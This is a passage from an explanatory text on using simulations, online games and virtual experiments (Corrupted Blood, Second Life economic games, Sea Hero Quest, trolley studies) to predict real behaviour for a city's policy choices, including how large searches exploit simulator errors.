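Shrinking the predictions corrects the budget, but it can change their ranking, and so the city's choice, only if some are more uncertain than others. Suppose the city has already tried another message in a small human trial, which gave an estimate of 1.5 points with an error of only 0.5. That estimate shrinks to 1.2, which puts the tested message ahead of the simulated winner.

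Ben-Haim and commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* both ask where the prior should come from. It has to come from outside the simulation, so the city needs records of how much real messages have achieved and how far off earlier simulations were. The formula also assumes that predictions are right on average, so a simulator that exaggerates every effect, as some language models do, needs a separate correction.

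### Searching harder with a flawed simulator

A language model can write thousands of messages as easily as ten. If the prediction errors are random and well behaved, searching through more messages still finds better ones, but it widens the gap between their predicted and actual effects. With 1,000 messages in the example above, the top-ranked message has a predicted effect of 7.2 points and an actual effect of about 1.4.

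Some simulators also have exploitable errors, where certain inputs reliably produce predictions far better than the real results. Suppose one message in every 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the simulator predict a 15-point saving when the real effect is zero. The other messages are as before.

| Messages searched | Average prediction for the winner | Average real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 points | 0.7 points |
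| 100 | 6.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 12.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 15.0 points | 0.0 points |

The flaw rarely turns up in a small search but almost always does in a very large one. As the search grows, the predicted results keep improving while the actual results get worse. Shrinking every prediction to a fifth of its size doesn't solve this, because the flawed message's 15 points become 3, which still puts it first. Running the simulator again doesn't help either, because the same phrase triggers the same error. Real messages differ by only about a point, so such a large prediction ought to make the city suspicious, but a program that simply looks for the highest number will select the flawed message.

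Searches tend to find such errors because a simulator is usually least reliable for options unlike those in its data. Xu's networks failed in those conditions, and a program free to choose any tax rate or message can easily choose such an option. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a search for better tax rules on a simulated population, whose members vote periodically on who sets the rules. The paper presents these votes as a way to ease the Lucas critique, because they let the rules change with the economy. But if all the simulated voters share an error about how people respond to tax, their votes won't reveal it.

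A researcher can run the same kind of search by hand, rewriting the instructions to a language model until it gives the answer they want. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* calls this "prompt hacking" and recommends reporting results for many versions of the instructions. That would expose a result that depends on a particular wording, but not an error that appears in every version.

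## What records of play in online games have shown

The developer of an online game can change one rule for thousands of people, leave it alone for thousands of others, and record what both groups do. Cities can rarely run such experiments. In the 2000s, several social scientists began to see these games as possible laboratories for studying whole societies.

### The case for a laboratory of players

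*Virtual Worlds as Petri Dishes for the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Castronova and Falk, 2008) defines a virtual world as a computer-generated place that persists when nobody is logged in and where people act through characters called avatars. A popular game runs many copies of its world on separate servers, each with its own players. Castronova and Falk compare these servers to Petri dishes. Because the copies start out identical, a researcher could change one variable on some of them and watch the results for months. Nobody can do this with countries, and laboratory experiments usually involve a few dozen people for a few hours.

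Castronova had already found unplanned comparisons of this kind. He looked at where EverQuest players gathered to trade and which battlefields Dark Age of Camelot players chose. In both cases, people care more about being where others are than about the place itself. Economists have a well-developed theory of such choices but had rarely tested it, because testing it requires many people.

The Petri dish analogy is imperfect because players, unlike bacteria, usually choose their server. A difference between two servers may therefore come from who joined them, unless the researcher assigns people at random. Purpose-built worlds avoid this problem but are expensive. The small one that Castronova's team built took students almost two years and a $250,000 grant, and launching a commercial game in 2003 cost about $7 million on average.

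Castronova and Falk also argue that the setting has to suit the question. A rat maze is nothing like ordinary life, yet scientists have learned a good deal from it about how mammals think, because that question is general. A specific question, such as how American families react to last night's news, needs a setting that closely resembles the real one. By that standard, a fantasy game may be suitable for testing a general principle about prices but poorly suited to finding out what a particular city's households would pay for heat.

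### The mapping principle

Dmitri Williams, a communication researcher at the University of Southern California, coined the term "mapping principle" for the assumption behind this work, that people behave in virtual worlds much as they do outside them. He thought researchers had to establish it case by case, since the risks and rewards of a game often have no real-world equivalent, and he borrowed several tests for this from the study of measurement.

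Suppose the city wants to use the town-building game to study how residents save electricity. A measure has face validity if it looks like the behaviour being studied, as switching off virtual street lamps does to some extent. It has concurrent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same behaviour, and predictive validity if it is related to the things it should be related to, such as players' own electricity bills. Williams thought external validity depended mainly on whether players feel the risks and costs as strongly as they would offline.

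A result can pass these tests and still hold only for certain worlds and groups. Williams discussed experiments in which people given taller avatars behaved more confidently, as taller people tend to do offline. These experiments used pairs of human-looking avatars, so the result might not hold in a crowd or in a game with non-human avatars. Also, even if people bring habits into a virtual world, they may not keep habits they pick up there after they leave.

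In *Massively multiplayer online games as living laboratories*, Ducheneaut (2010) thought that assuming a direct mapping between play and real behaviour was too optimistic in some cases, though less so than people might expect. Where the mapping breaks down, he thought researchers should be able to explain why and allow for the cause. This is hard to do in time for a forecast, because researchers discover the breakdown by comparing play with real behaviour, and a city that already had records of that behaviour would have less need of the game.

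Deterding (2016), in *Gameplay*, objected that play is a frame, a type of situation with its own norms, and that just calling an activity a game can change what people do. For example, bluffing a friend out of everything he owns is acceptable in a card game but would be a betrayal elsewhere. Deterding suspected that researchers had found a close match between behaviour in games and behaviour outside them partly because they looked at trade, where people are expected to pursue their own advantage in both settings. Buying shares in a game is probably similar to buying them on a phone, except that players are somewhat bolder, while a virtual sword fight has little in common with a real one. He suggested that if play made people bolder by a consistent amount, researchers could measure the difference and subtract it.

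Vili Lehdonvirta argued that the term "virtual world" leads researchers to design studies around false assumptions. Even when a game looks like a small country, its players have jobs, friends and bank accounts outside it, and some sell their virtual gold for real money.

### Prices and money

Williams, Castronova and colleagues used those sales to help measure the economy of EverQuest II, a fantasy role-playing game. Its owner, Sony Online Entertainment, gave them 314 million transactions, which they analysed in "As Real as Real?" in 2009. According to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?*, prices on one server rose by more than 50% in five months as the population changed and a lot of money entered the game. Based on what the game's currency sold for on sites such as eBay, the team valued a server's output at $11 to $14 per registered player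 per month, about the level of Liberia or Burundi.

More money chasing goods raised prices, as economists would expect, but prices swung much more than in most countries. Williams suggested that virtual economies might resemble frontier, developing or black-market ones. That may be right, but almost any set of figures will resemble some real economy, so a forecaster would have to say beforehand which one the game stands for. Players also kept much of what they made for their own use, whereas people in rich countries sell nearly everything they produce. The players were richer than average too, with a mean household income of $84,000 against $57,000 in the general population, according to International Business Times' *Virtual economies in videogames used as case studies*.

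Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, the in-house economist of the space game EVE Online, said that he had found no economic theory that failed there. In Reason's *A Video Game Economy the Size of a Small Country*, he adds that theory seems to apply even better in the game than in real life because the game has fewer distortions. That is helpful for teaching economics, but a government deciding on a tax has to deal with the distortions.

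*A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World* (Castronova, Bell and colleagues, 2008) reports a controlled experiment in Arden, a small virtual world the researchers had built. They used the last digit of 43 students' Social Security numbers to assign them to two copies of Arden. The copies were identical except that merchants sold a healing potion for 15 gold pieces in one and 30 in the other. Over a month, the students bought an average of 27.1 potions at the lower price and 15.4 at the higher price, a fall of 43%.

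Players in a fantasy game evidently still notice prices, but the test was easy to pass. Even players who spent their gold at random would tend to buy fewer potions at double the price, because their gold would run out sooner. The team divided the 43% fall in sales by the 100% price rise to get an elasticity of demand of −0.43, and considered this normal because most real estimates that Castronova had seen lay between −0.05 and −2. Sales can't fall by more than 100%, so after a doubling of the price, any fall of 5% or more would have counted as normal.

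The game's software also didn't record who bought each potion. The researchers counted what was left in the shops and had to assume how much purchases varied between students. Under their assumption, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, but if purchases varied twice as much, it would not be statistically significant by the usual threshold. The students came from two courses on video games, and about nine in ten were men.

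### Personal space between avatars

Deterding expected behaviour such as trade to map well. *The Unbearable Likeness of Being Digital* (Yee, Bailenson and colleagues, 2007) examined behaviour less like trade, namely posture in Second Life, a virtual world with no set goals. Over seven weeks, six assistants went through its 688 zones, using a script to record the position and direction of nearby avatars. The researchers kept 835 pairs that stood within 3.66 metres of each other, the distance at which people usually talk.

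Mixed pairs stood closest, at 2.09 metres on average. The researchers report that male pairs stood further apart than female pairs, as their hypothesis predicted, but the averages were practically the same, at 2.36 and 2.34 metres. The real-world benchmark is also weakly supported. In a review of 110 earlier studies of people, only 27 found that men keep the most distance from each other and women the least.

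The evidence on gaze is a little better. People who stand very close tend to look away, which keeps the encounter from becoming too intimate, and avatars did too. But the correlation was only 0.10, so distance accounted for about 1% of the variation in gaze. Male pairs turned away from each other more than other pairs did, but only indoors. Jarrett (2006), in *Get out of my cyberspace!*, points out that the researchers recorded the gender of the avatars, not of the people controlling them, so the "male pairs" may have included women.

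The Psychologist describes an experiment in which Doron Friedman and colleagues programmed an avatar with no owner to walk up to people in Second Life. Most of them backed away. Some physical habits seem to persist when people act through a keyboard, but effects this small are of little use for design decisions such as how far apart to put the seats in a waiting room.

### The last days of ArcheAge

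Online games also let researchers observe situations they could never create in real life. Before releasing the fantasy game ArcheAge, its Korean developer ran several closed tests for invited players, and at the end of each it deleted every character and everything they owned. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) examines what people do when their actions will soon have no consequences, using 275 million records of 81,174 players from the fourth test, which ran for 11 weeks in 2011 and 2012.

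Society in the game did not collapse, and only 334 players committed a "murder", the game's term for killing a character of one's own race, in the last two weeks. Murders did, however, become more common relative to permitted combat. The researchers expected players to go on a spending spree because their money was about to vanish, but they didn't find one. The mood of public chat stayed level or became slightly more positive. On their last day, players sent more messages, formed more groups and gave away more items than usual, but they largely stopped completing quests and raising their characters' levels. The title refers to a saying attributed to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if the world were to end tomorrow.

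Kang and colleagues also looked at players who quit before the test ended. On their last day, attacking other players was among the six actions most likely to increase, whereas it ranked 48th among those who stayed to the end. Neither group had any penalty left to fear, so the absence of punishment can't by itself explain the attacks. The researchers think people who quit had lost their attachment to the game. Another possibility is that an attack on the test's final day hardly hurts anyone, because the victim's character is about to disappear too.

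The researchers present the test as a rough approximation of the end of the world, but concede that no humans die and that players may have known the routine from three earlier tests. A closer comparison might be the final weeks in an office that is about to close, when people stop working towards promotion and arrange farewell drinks. Even for that, the records can only support a prediction that people will invest less in a future they won't have, not an estimate of how much less.

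### The Corrupted Blood outbreak

The best-known case began by accident. On 13 September 2005 Blizzard Entertainment, the developer of World of Warcraft, released an update that opened a new area for powerful characters. Hakkar, a winged serpent at the centre of the area, infected some of its attackers with a disease called Corrupted Blood, which passed to anyone nearby. Blizzard intended the disease only to make the fight against Hakkar harder.

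Lofgren and Fefferman (2007), in *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds*, reconstructed how the disease got out. Many players teleported back to the capital cities while still infected. Some also had pets, animals that fight beside them. The game heavily penalises players who let a pet die, so owners put sick pets into a kind of storage, where the disease stayed active. When they called the pets back in a crowded city, a new outbreak began. Judging by players' accounts, pets spread the disease more than their owners did.

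In the cities weaker characters died very quickly. The outbreak might have ended as survivors left town or stopped playing, but the computer-controlled shopkeepers and soldiers kept it going. Blizzard had made them very tough to stop players from bullying them, so they carried the disease without dying from it. Healers also revived dead players, who then caught it again. Lofgren and Fefferman estimate that in the capitals each case caused about 100 others per hour. A person with measles, one of the most contagious human diseases, infects perhaps 12 to 18 others over the whole illness in a population without immunity.

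Blizzard tried to quarantine infected players but failed because the disease spread too fast, parts of the game world couldn't be sealed off, and players probably resisted. The company eventually reset the servers and removed the disease. The outbreak lasted only a few days, according to Nautilus' *How World of Warcraft Might Help Head Off the Next Pandemic*.

Epidemiologists were interested in how players had behaved. Some with healing powers rushed towards the sick, and may have prolonged the outbreak by keeping infected players alive and carrying the disease to other places. Others fled or shut themselves away. Kang and colleagues, summarising earlier work on the incident, mention players who deliberately infected their pets and released them in crowds, and others who sold fake cures.

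### What epidemiologists hoped to learn

Epidemiologists already had agent-based models, simulations in which many artificial individuals move about and infect each other. Lofgren and Fefferman complained that programmers had to base those individuals on how people behave when there is no epidemic. They proposed that researchers and game companies deliberately release diseases in games, as part of the story, with realistic rates of infection and death. Servers would record what players did, and researchers could repeat the outbreak on other servers. They could study, for example, whether people stop helping the sick once the risk passes a certain level. Before using the results in computer models of real diseases, researchers would recreate historical outbreaks in the game and check that they unfolded in a similar way.

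Ran Balicer made a similar proposal the same year in *Modeling infectious diseases dissemination through online role-playing games*. In *Halting HIV/AIDS with avatars and havatars*, Gordon, Björklund and colleagues (2009) suggested studying HIV this way, assuming that people behave through their avatars much as they would in person. That is a strong assumption for sexual behaviour, where a real mistake can mean lifelong illness.

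Many of the same things happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nurses and doctors kept treating patients at risk to themselves, wealthy residents left large cities, people without symptoms spread the virus, some broke quarantine, and sellers promoted false cures. The pandemic also supported the complaint about models. Breban and Vardavas (2026) write in *Modeling the impact of human behavior on infectious disease epidemiology* that it exposed the limits of treating behaviour as a fixed number.

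These parallels are weaker evidence than they seem. People also fled London and bought quack remedies during the plague of 1665, so such behaviour was known long before online games. A health department needs to know how many people will do each of these things, and when. Deliberate infection was a memorable part of the World of Warcraft outbreak but was rare in 2020, so a planner who took its frequency from the game would have prepared for much more of it than occurred.

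Players lose little by dying, which explains much of the difference. Suppose a healer in the game has a 50% chance of dying when she helps, and dying sets her back ten minutes. She then loses five minutes on average by helping. A nurse who has 40 years left to live and a 1% chance of dying loses almost five months on average. The low stakes in the game therefore make players more willing to help, but they also make players more willing to spread the disease as a prank and give them little reason to flee. Deterding's idea of subtracting a constant won't work here, because the low stakes make some behaviours more common and others less common. Revival also changes how the disease spreads, since every player who comes back to life can catch it again.

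Lofgren and Fefferman accept that resurrection encourages risk, but they think researchers could estimate how much. They also stress that players spend months building up their characters and care what happens to them, which is plausible for some losses. A player who could lose a character permanently might behave much more cautiously than the players of 2005. An experiment could test this by making death permanent on some servers, but the company running the game would have to be willing to anger its customers.

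No health authority appears to have based a decision on Corrupted Blood. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reportedly approached Blizzard about the data, but Lofgren and Fefferman write that the game could not record the outbreak to research standards. The infection rate they give is their own estimate.

Later researchers built small epidemic games of their own. In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment* (2013), Chen, Griffith and colleagues had people play repeatedly while a virtual disease spread among them, and let them pay for protection. More players did so when protection was cheaper or when the game reported more infections, although the effect of those reports depended on how long the epidemic had lasted. How often players had been infected while unprotected also affected whether they paid for protection later. This experiment is more useful to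 a modeller than the events of 2005, because the researchers set the costs and recorded every choice. Its results could suggest that a health department should make masks free and publish case numbers, but it would take a trial with real masks to measure how many more people would then wear one.

### From telemetry to a decision

Telemetry, the automatic record of what players do, captures large numbers of real choices. But developers choose what to log for the purpose of running a game. Arden's software didn't link purchases to buyers, Second Life's scripts couldn't retrieve an avatar's gender, and the ArcheAge records left out private chat.

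Players also respond to rules that designers made to keep them playing. Gundry and Deterding (2019), in *Validity Threats in Quantitative Data Collection with Games*, give the example of a game meant to find out which ice cream people like. If answering "chocolate" helps a player win, people who prefer strawberry will say chocolate. Developers also change their games all the time, and often test different versions on different players. An outside researcher may not know this, and could mistake the effect of an update for a change in the players.

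Players also choose their games, and reweighting can only partly correct for this. A more serious gap is that the studies of EverQuest II, Arden, Second Life and ArcheAge did not compare people's play with what the same people did in a similar situation outside the game. Privacy was one obstacle. Sony removed all personal information before handing over its data, and the agreement between Kang's team and ArcheAge's developer ruled out anything that could identify players. These sensible protections made it impossible to check whether players who are thrifty in a game are also thrifty outside it. To find out, researchers have to recruit players who agree to share both kinds of record.

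Game records are much more reliable for decisions about the game itself. Kang and colleagues advise developers to test levelling and quests early, because players abandon them as the end of the test approaches. The records come from nearly the same setting as the one where the advice would be used, and a developer who doubts the advice can try it on half the players in the next test. The city can use a town-building game to list things to investigate, such as whether people hoard power after the first shortage. To set a tariff, it would need at least some residents who both play the game and let the city read their meters.

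## Experiments comparing virtual and real behaviour

Researchers have compared virtual and real behaviour in driving, navigation, sharing money and several other tasks. Some measured the same people in both settings. Others gave the same task to different people in each setting, which is easier to arrange but makes it harder to tell whether a difference comes from the setting or the people.

### Relative and absolute validity

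Driving researchers judge a simulator by its absolute and relative validity. It has absolute validity if measurements in the simulator match those on the road, for example if people take a bend at the same speed in both. It has relative validity if conditions rank in the same order in both, for example if the bend that slows drivers most in the simulator also slows them most on the road, even if their speeds differ.

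Godley, Triggs and Fildes applied both standards in *Driving Simulator Validation for Speed Research* (2002). Twenty-four people drove a car fitted with measuring equipment, and 20 others drove a simulator. Rumble strips crossed the road before some stop signs and bends but not others. The strips changed how drivers slowed down in much the same way in both settings, so the simulator had relative validity. It lacked absolute validity for speed because people generally drove faster in the car.

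This study is unusually relevant to acting on simulated behaviour because rumble strips are an intervention. A road authority could reasonably use such a simulator to decide where strips are worth trying, but not to predict how fast cars will enter the bend. Even the drivers on the real road may have been more careful than usual, because they knew that researchers were recording them.

A simulator that lowers every speed by 10 km/h lacks absolute validity but still correctly measures how much the strips slow people down. If a simulator instead halves every change in speed, it ranks the conditions just as well but shows only half the strips' true effect.

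### From a phone game to city streets

In the phone game Sea Hero Quest, players memorise a map and then steer a boat to numbered buoys in order. Its developers hope it could help doctors detect Alzheimer's disease, because getting lost is among the earliest symptoms. That would work only if people who get lost in the game also get lost in the real world.

*Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding* (Coutrot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) compared game and street navigation in 23 young adults in London and 26 in Paris. Each person played five levels on a tablet, then walked six routes in an unfamiliar neighbourhood. They had up to a minute to memorise a map before looking for a series of distinctive doors, while a phone recorded how far they walked. People who took long detours in the game tended to do so in the streets too, with a correlation of 0.46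 in London and 0.57 in Paris. Game performance therefore accounted for about a fifth of the variation in street performance in London and a third in Paris. This makes the game useful for comparing groups, but one person's score would often be a poor predictor of their street performance.

The researchers also checked that the game wasn't just measuring skill with a tablet. In the first level, players can see the goal from the start and only need to control the boat. Performance on that level had almost no correlation with performance in the streets (0.06), whereas the correlation for the hardest level was 0.44.

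In a second task, however, performance in the game showed no clear correlation with performance in the real world. Players followed a winding river and then chose the direction of their starting point, while walkers pointed back to theirs after several turns. The game offered only three directions, which may have been too crude a measure, and walkers could use buildings and the street grid to orient themselves.

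Men did better than women at wayfinding in both settings, by 0.89 standard deviations in the game and 0.59 in the streets, though the sample was so small that the true gaps could be equal. The larger gap in the game does not seem to come from men having more practice with games, since the men and women reported playing for about the same number of hours.

The game was much less informative about older people. Goodroe, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting real-world navigation performance from a virtual navigation task in older adults*, repeated the London test with 20 people aged 54 to 74. Only one of the four navigation levels predicted how well they did in the streets, with a correlation of 0.41. The researchers suggest that this level was neither too easy nor too hard to separate good navigators from poor ones. That is plausible, but four tests on pure noise would produce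 at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

In that same level, 67% of the younger Londoners but only 10% of the older group finished before the game offered help. Yet on the hardest route through the streets, the older group reached 79% of the doors and the younger group 74%. The older volunteers were unusually fit and mentally sharp, since they had to walk for two hours and pass a cognitive test. That partly explains how well they did on the streets, but not why they did badly in the game. Some of them mentioned checking whether a door's number was odd or even and then searching one side of the road, a trick that works only in a real street. A city that used the game to decide how many extra signs its older pedestrians need would probably put up too many.

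These studies also compare people rather than interventions. People who navigate well in the game tend to navigate well in the street, but this doesn't show that a new sign would help equally in both. Researchers would have to add the sign in both places to find out, as Godley and colleagues did with rumble strips.

### Sharing money as an avatar

For *Virtual world experimentation* (2009), Chesney, Chuah and Hoffmann paid users of Second Life to play five standard economic games, with 31 to 64 people in each. They approached avatars in busy places and seated them in virtual cubicles that blocked their view of one another. They had no laboratory group of their own and instead compared their results with published ones.

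In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Second Life users offered 45.7% on average, very close to the 44% to 45% in the four earlier samples. But their offers had a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points, about twice that in three of the four samples, partly because a few people offered far more than half.

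In the dictator game, where the other player has no say, Second Life users gave away 43%, while students in three earlier samples had given about 24%. Chesney and colleagues instead compared the Second Life users with warehouse workers, who were closer to them in age, and found no significant difference. Age may well explain the gap with the students, since older people tend to give more in this game. But the published averages they list run from 24% to 45%, so a wide range of results would have matched at least one. The Second Life users also sent their decisions to an experimenter by private message, which may have made them more generous.

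Players of a public good game choose how much to put into a common fund that benefits the whole group. Contributions in Second Life fell over ten rounds, as they do in laboratories. They averaged 50% of each player's money, compared with 44% in the benchmark study, and again the difference was not significant. But with only 32 players in one study and 40 in the other, true contributions in Second Life could be anywhere from about 5 points lower to 18 points higher. Even that range is too narrow, because players in the same group influence each other. Samples of this size can confirm a pattern such as the decline, but they can't show that the amounts match.

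The exception was the minimum-effort game, in which each player's pay depends partly on the lowest effort anyone in the group chooses. Second Life users chose significantly higher efforts than the students in the benchmark study. Two laboratory studies of the game also differed from each other, though less clearly, so there was no stable laboratory result to compare with the virtual one.

In *The lab versus the virtual lab and virtual field*, Fiedler and Haruvy (2009) ran their own laboratory group. In their trust game, the first player receives about €2.50 and can send any part of it to a second player. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Before playing, some participants spent 15 minutes in Second Life, chatting in small groups of avatars about topics unrelated to the game.

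| Group | People | Share sent | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no chat | 40 | 50.5% | 34.7% |
| Students, chat through avatars | 136 | 74.5% | 38.2% |
| Second Life residents, chat through avatars | 216 | 59.5% | 29.1% |

The chat raised the amount that students sent by 24 points. Under the same conditions, Second Life residents sent 15 points less than students. These differences largely cancel out. If the researchers had compared only students without the chat and Second Life residents with it, they would have found a gap of 9 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 20 senders in one group and 108 in the other. They might then have concluded that the virtual world reproduces the laboratory, even though both the chat and the choice of participants had changed behaviour a great deal.

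The study doesn't show what caused either change. The first group had no conversation, so talking alone may explain the increase. Fiedler and Haruvy point out that the money was worth more to the residents, because wages in Second Life were low. Students also knew that the people monitoring the chat were close by, while a resident's monitor might be on another continent. And a virtual world that encourages business may attract less generous people. But residents reported slightly more trust in their partners than students did, so ranking the two groups by their questionnaire answers would have given the wrong order.

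Both teams compared behaviour in a virtual world with behaviour in a laboratory, but neither tested whether people who trust a stranger with €2.50 in either setting are also more willing to lend money to a neighbour.

### Stopping to help

In *Real Behavior in Virtual Environments*, Kozlov and Johansen (2010) used a simple computer game to repeat two well-known findings, that people help less when they are in a hurry and when other people are present. Players searching for the way out of a labyrinth met characters who asked for help. Players helped less often under time pressure. A few virtual bystanders made no clear difference, but a larger crowd reduced helping.

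In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, participants overheard what sounded like someone having a seizure. When they thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% when they thought four others were listening. The game therefore reproduced the direction of the bystander effect but seems to have needed more bystanders to produce it. A likely reason is that virtual bystanders can't take a real share of the responsibility, whereas players in a hurry do lose time by stopping. A planner could use such a game to explore whether rushed commuters ignore someone who needs help, but not to estimate how many people must be on the platform before nobody helps.

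### Shocks that might be real

The stakes in these games were small. Psychologists who study moral choice often ask about much larger stakes that they can't create, so they rely on imagined cases. The best known is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a version of the trolley problem with mice. They showed 192 students, one at a time, a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 34% said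 they would not, compared with only 16% of the students facing the cages who did not press it.

The majority choice was the same in both versions, but the share who refused was more than twice as high in the written version as in the real one. The real version did not fully convince the students, who said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Hindsight may have raised that figure, because the researchers asked during the same conversation in which they revealed that the mice were safe. Most of the students had felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the 12 who were completely certain that no shock would come did not change the results.

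All the students had also judged ten imaginary dilemmas, rating on a five-point scale how appropriate it was to harm a few to save more. Among those who read about the mice, each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14. Among those who faced the cages, the odds rose by a factor of only 1.35, which was not significant. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical judgments do not predict real behaviour. However, students who approved of sacrificing a few had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable.

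Evans and Brandt (2019) questioned whether the ratings predicted the two kinds of choice differently, and the numbers support their doubt. Chance could easily produce a gap between 1.35 and 2.14 in samples of this size, and the result from the cages is compatible with any value from about 0.7 to 2.7. The study is therefore weak evidence that hypothetical judgments predict nothing. Plunkett and Greene (2019) also disputed the analysis but agreed that researchers can't replace real decisions with hypothetical ones. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, added that earlier experiments had already compared the two. Their own experiment used meals for Ugandan children as the stakes. They also distinguished judgment from behaviour. Participants judged what was appropriate in the ten dilemmas, whereas the cage experiment recorded what people did.

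Bostyn's team later replaced the mice with people. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants decided whether a real electric shock would go to two volunteers or to a third instead. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict behaviour to some extent. The paper describes the link as moderate, while Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls it "only very modest". After watching the first shock, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly, and according to Bostyn the first decision did not predict the second.

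This finding is a bigger problem for a behaviour model than the weak link with hypothetical answers, because it concerns two real choices made by the same person a few minutes apart. Suppose a city asks residents which of two districts should lose power in a shortage. Even honest and accurate answers might poorly predict what residents will accept in the next shortage, when one district has already lost power.

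Real stakes can make people more willing to cause harm, but not always for selfish reasons. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) found that people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. In the mouse experiment, people were also more willing to inflict pain than the written answers suggested, but they did it to spare a larger number of mice. Bostyn and colleagues note that people also choose to sacrifice one for many more often in virtual reality than on paper. Virtual reality may therefore be closer to real behaviour than a written question is, although none of these experiments compared all three.

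### Skill and stakes

Virtual and real behaviour tend to match when a task depends on abilities that people use in the same way in both settings. Remembering a map, for example, is much the same problem on a tablet as in a street, and people have no incentive to do it badly on purpose. The match is less reliable when people have to weigh what they stand to gain or lose, because the virtual setting usually changes those gains and losses.

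The city's virtual flat is therefore better for testing whether residents can use a device than for predicting whether they will choose to. If four in ten residents can't find the timer on a virtual copy of a new thermostat, many will probably struggle with the real one, and the city should ask for a better design. Their willingness to turn off the virtual heating is much weaker evidence of what they would do at home on a cold January evening. Reputation also affects behaviour, as it did for the card dealers who supplied better cards at a show only when they had a reputation to protect. The virtual flat leaves this influence out, because no neighbours will remember what a resident did in the headset.

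Habits can make people do better or worse in real life than in a virtual environment. In a virtual flat, people look at each appliance and decide, whereas at home they may turn up the dial without thinking, so the virtual experiment would overstate how much they save. The older Londoners did better in the street than in the game because their habits were no use in the game. Context can also change results even when the stakes stay the same. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved a hypothetical trolley problem into a more familiar situation. In the original problem, people judged the action differently depending on the role of the person taking it, and this difference reversed in the familiar situation.

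The distinction between skill and stakes is only a rough guide. Navigation is a skill, yet the difference between age groups in the game was far from the real one. The ultimatum game involves real money, yet the average offer was almost exactly the same in virtual and real settings.

### Measurement problems in research games

A game can also distort results even when it suits the research question. Gundry and Deterding attribute many of these distortions to interactions between the parts of a game. They describe two versions of a racing game that researchers used to study violence. One rewarded players for destroying opponents and the other prevented it. The first version thus gave players a second way to compete, so any difference in aggression might have come from the competition instead of the violence. Comparing two different games is even riskier. One team chose a violent and a non-violent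 game that matched on heart rate, difficulty, enjoyment and several other measures, but critics pointed out that the games differed in competitiveness.

Many commercial games become easier for players who are struggling. This keeps people playing, but it also makes strong and weak players look alike, which would ruin a test like Sea Hero Quest. A slow connection can also be mistaken for a slow reaction. People who don't think of themselves as gamers may perform badly because they expect to.

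Measuring the same people twice removes differences between groups but introduces practice effects. Coutrot and colleagues had everyone play first and walk second, so some people may have learned more than others from the game about memorising a map. Goodroe and colleagues had half of their participants walk first, which stops practice from favouring one setting. Varying the order doesn't help much for tasks with a hidden solution, such as a puzzle, because people who have seen the answer can remember it the second time.

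The norms of play can distort results too. A generous person may compete ruthlessly only because the other players expect a proper contest. If researchers pay players according to how well they do, to make the stakes more realistic, they may also strengthen the players' wish to win.

Gundry and Deterding recommend altering a single game instead of comparing two, testing each change beforehand with the help of experienced game designers, and recording exactly which version people played. The city would need to do all three with its virtual flat. Suppose it shows half the participants a running energy bill and finds that they use less power. The bill tells them about cost, but it also gives them a score to beat. To separate the two effects, the city could show a third group a number that falls as they save power but has nothing to do with money. If that group saves just as much, the experiment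 has measured how people play the game rather than how they respond to cost.

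## Rules learned on simulated people and then tried on real ones

The experiments above only compare how people behave in two settings. Since 2018 several teams have tested what happens when a computer searches for a new rule on simulated people and researchers then impose the best one on real people, mostly in small online games with real money at stake. The city would be doing the same if it let software write its tariff.

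### How a rule comes out of recorded play

Researchers record people playing a game under several different rules. They train artificial players to imitate these people, usually by adjusting a neural network until it predicts each person's next move from what that person could see. A program then searches for the rule that gives the best outcome among the artificial players. Finally, new people play under that rule, and the researchers compare them with others who play under ordinary rules.

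The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. This usually takes far more attempts, often millions, than real players could provide.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers who did much of this work, describes a paradox in the method. Researchers need accurate imitators to find a good rule, but to make the imitators accurate they need records of people playing under that rule, which nobody can collect before the rule is found. The search therefore depends on guesses about how people would react to unfamiliar offers, and it can exploit wrong guesses, just as a search through thousands of messages can.

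### Sharing the proceeds of an investment

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, looked for a rule that players would vote for. In each of ten rounds, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%. A referee then shares out the fund. One player always receives 10 coins a round, while the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10.

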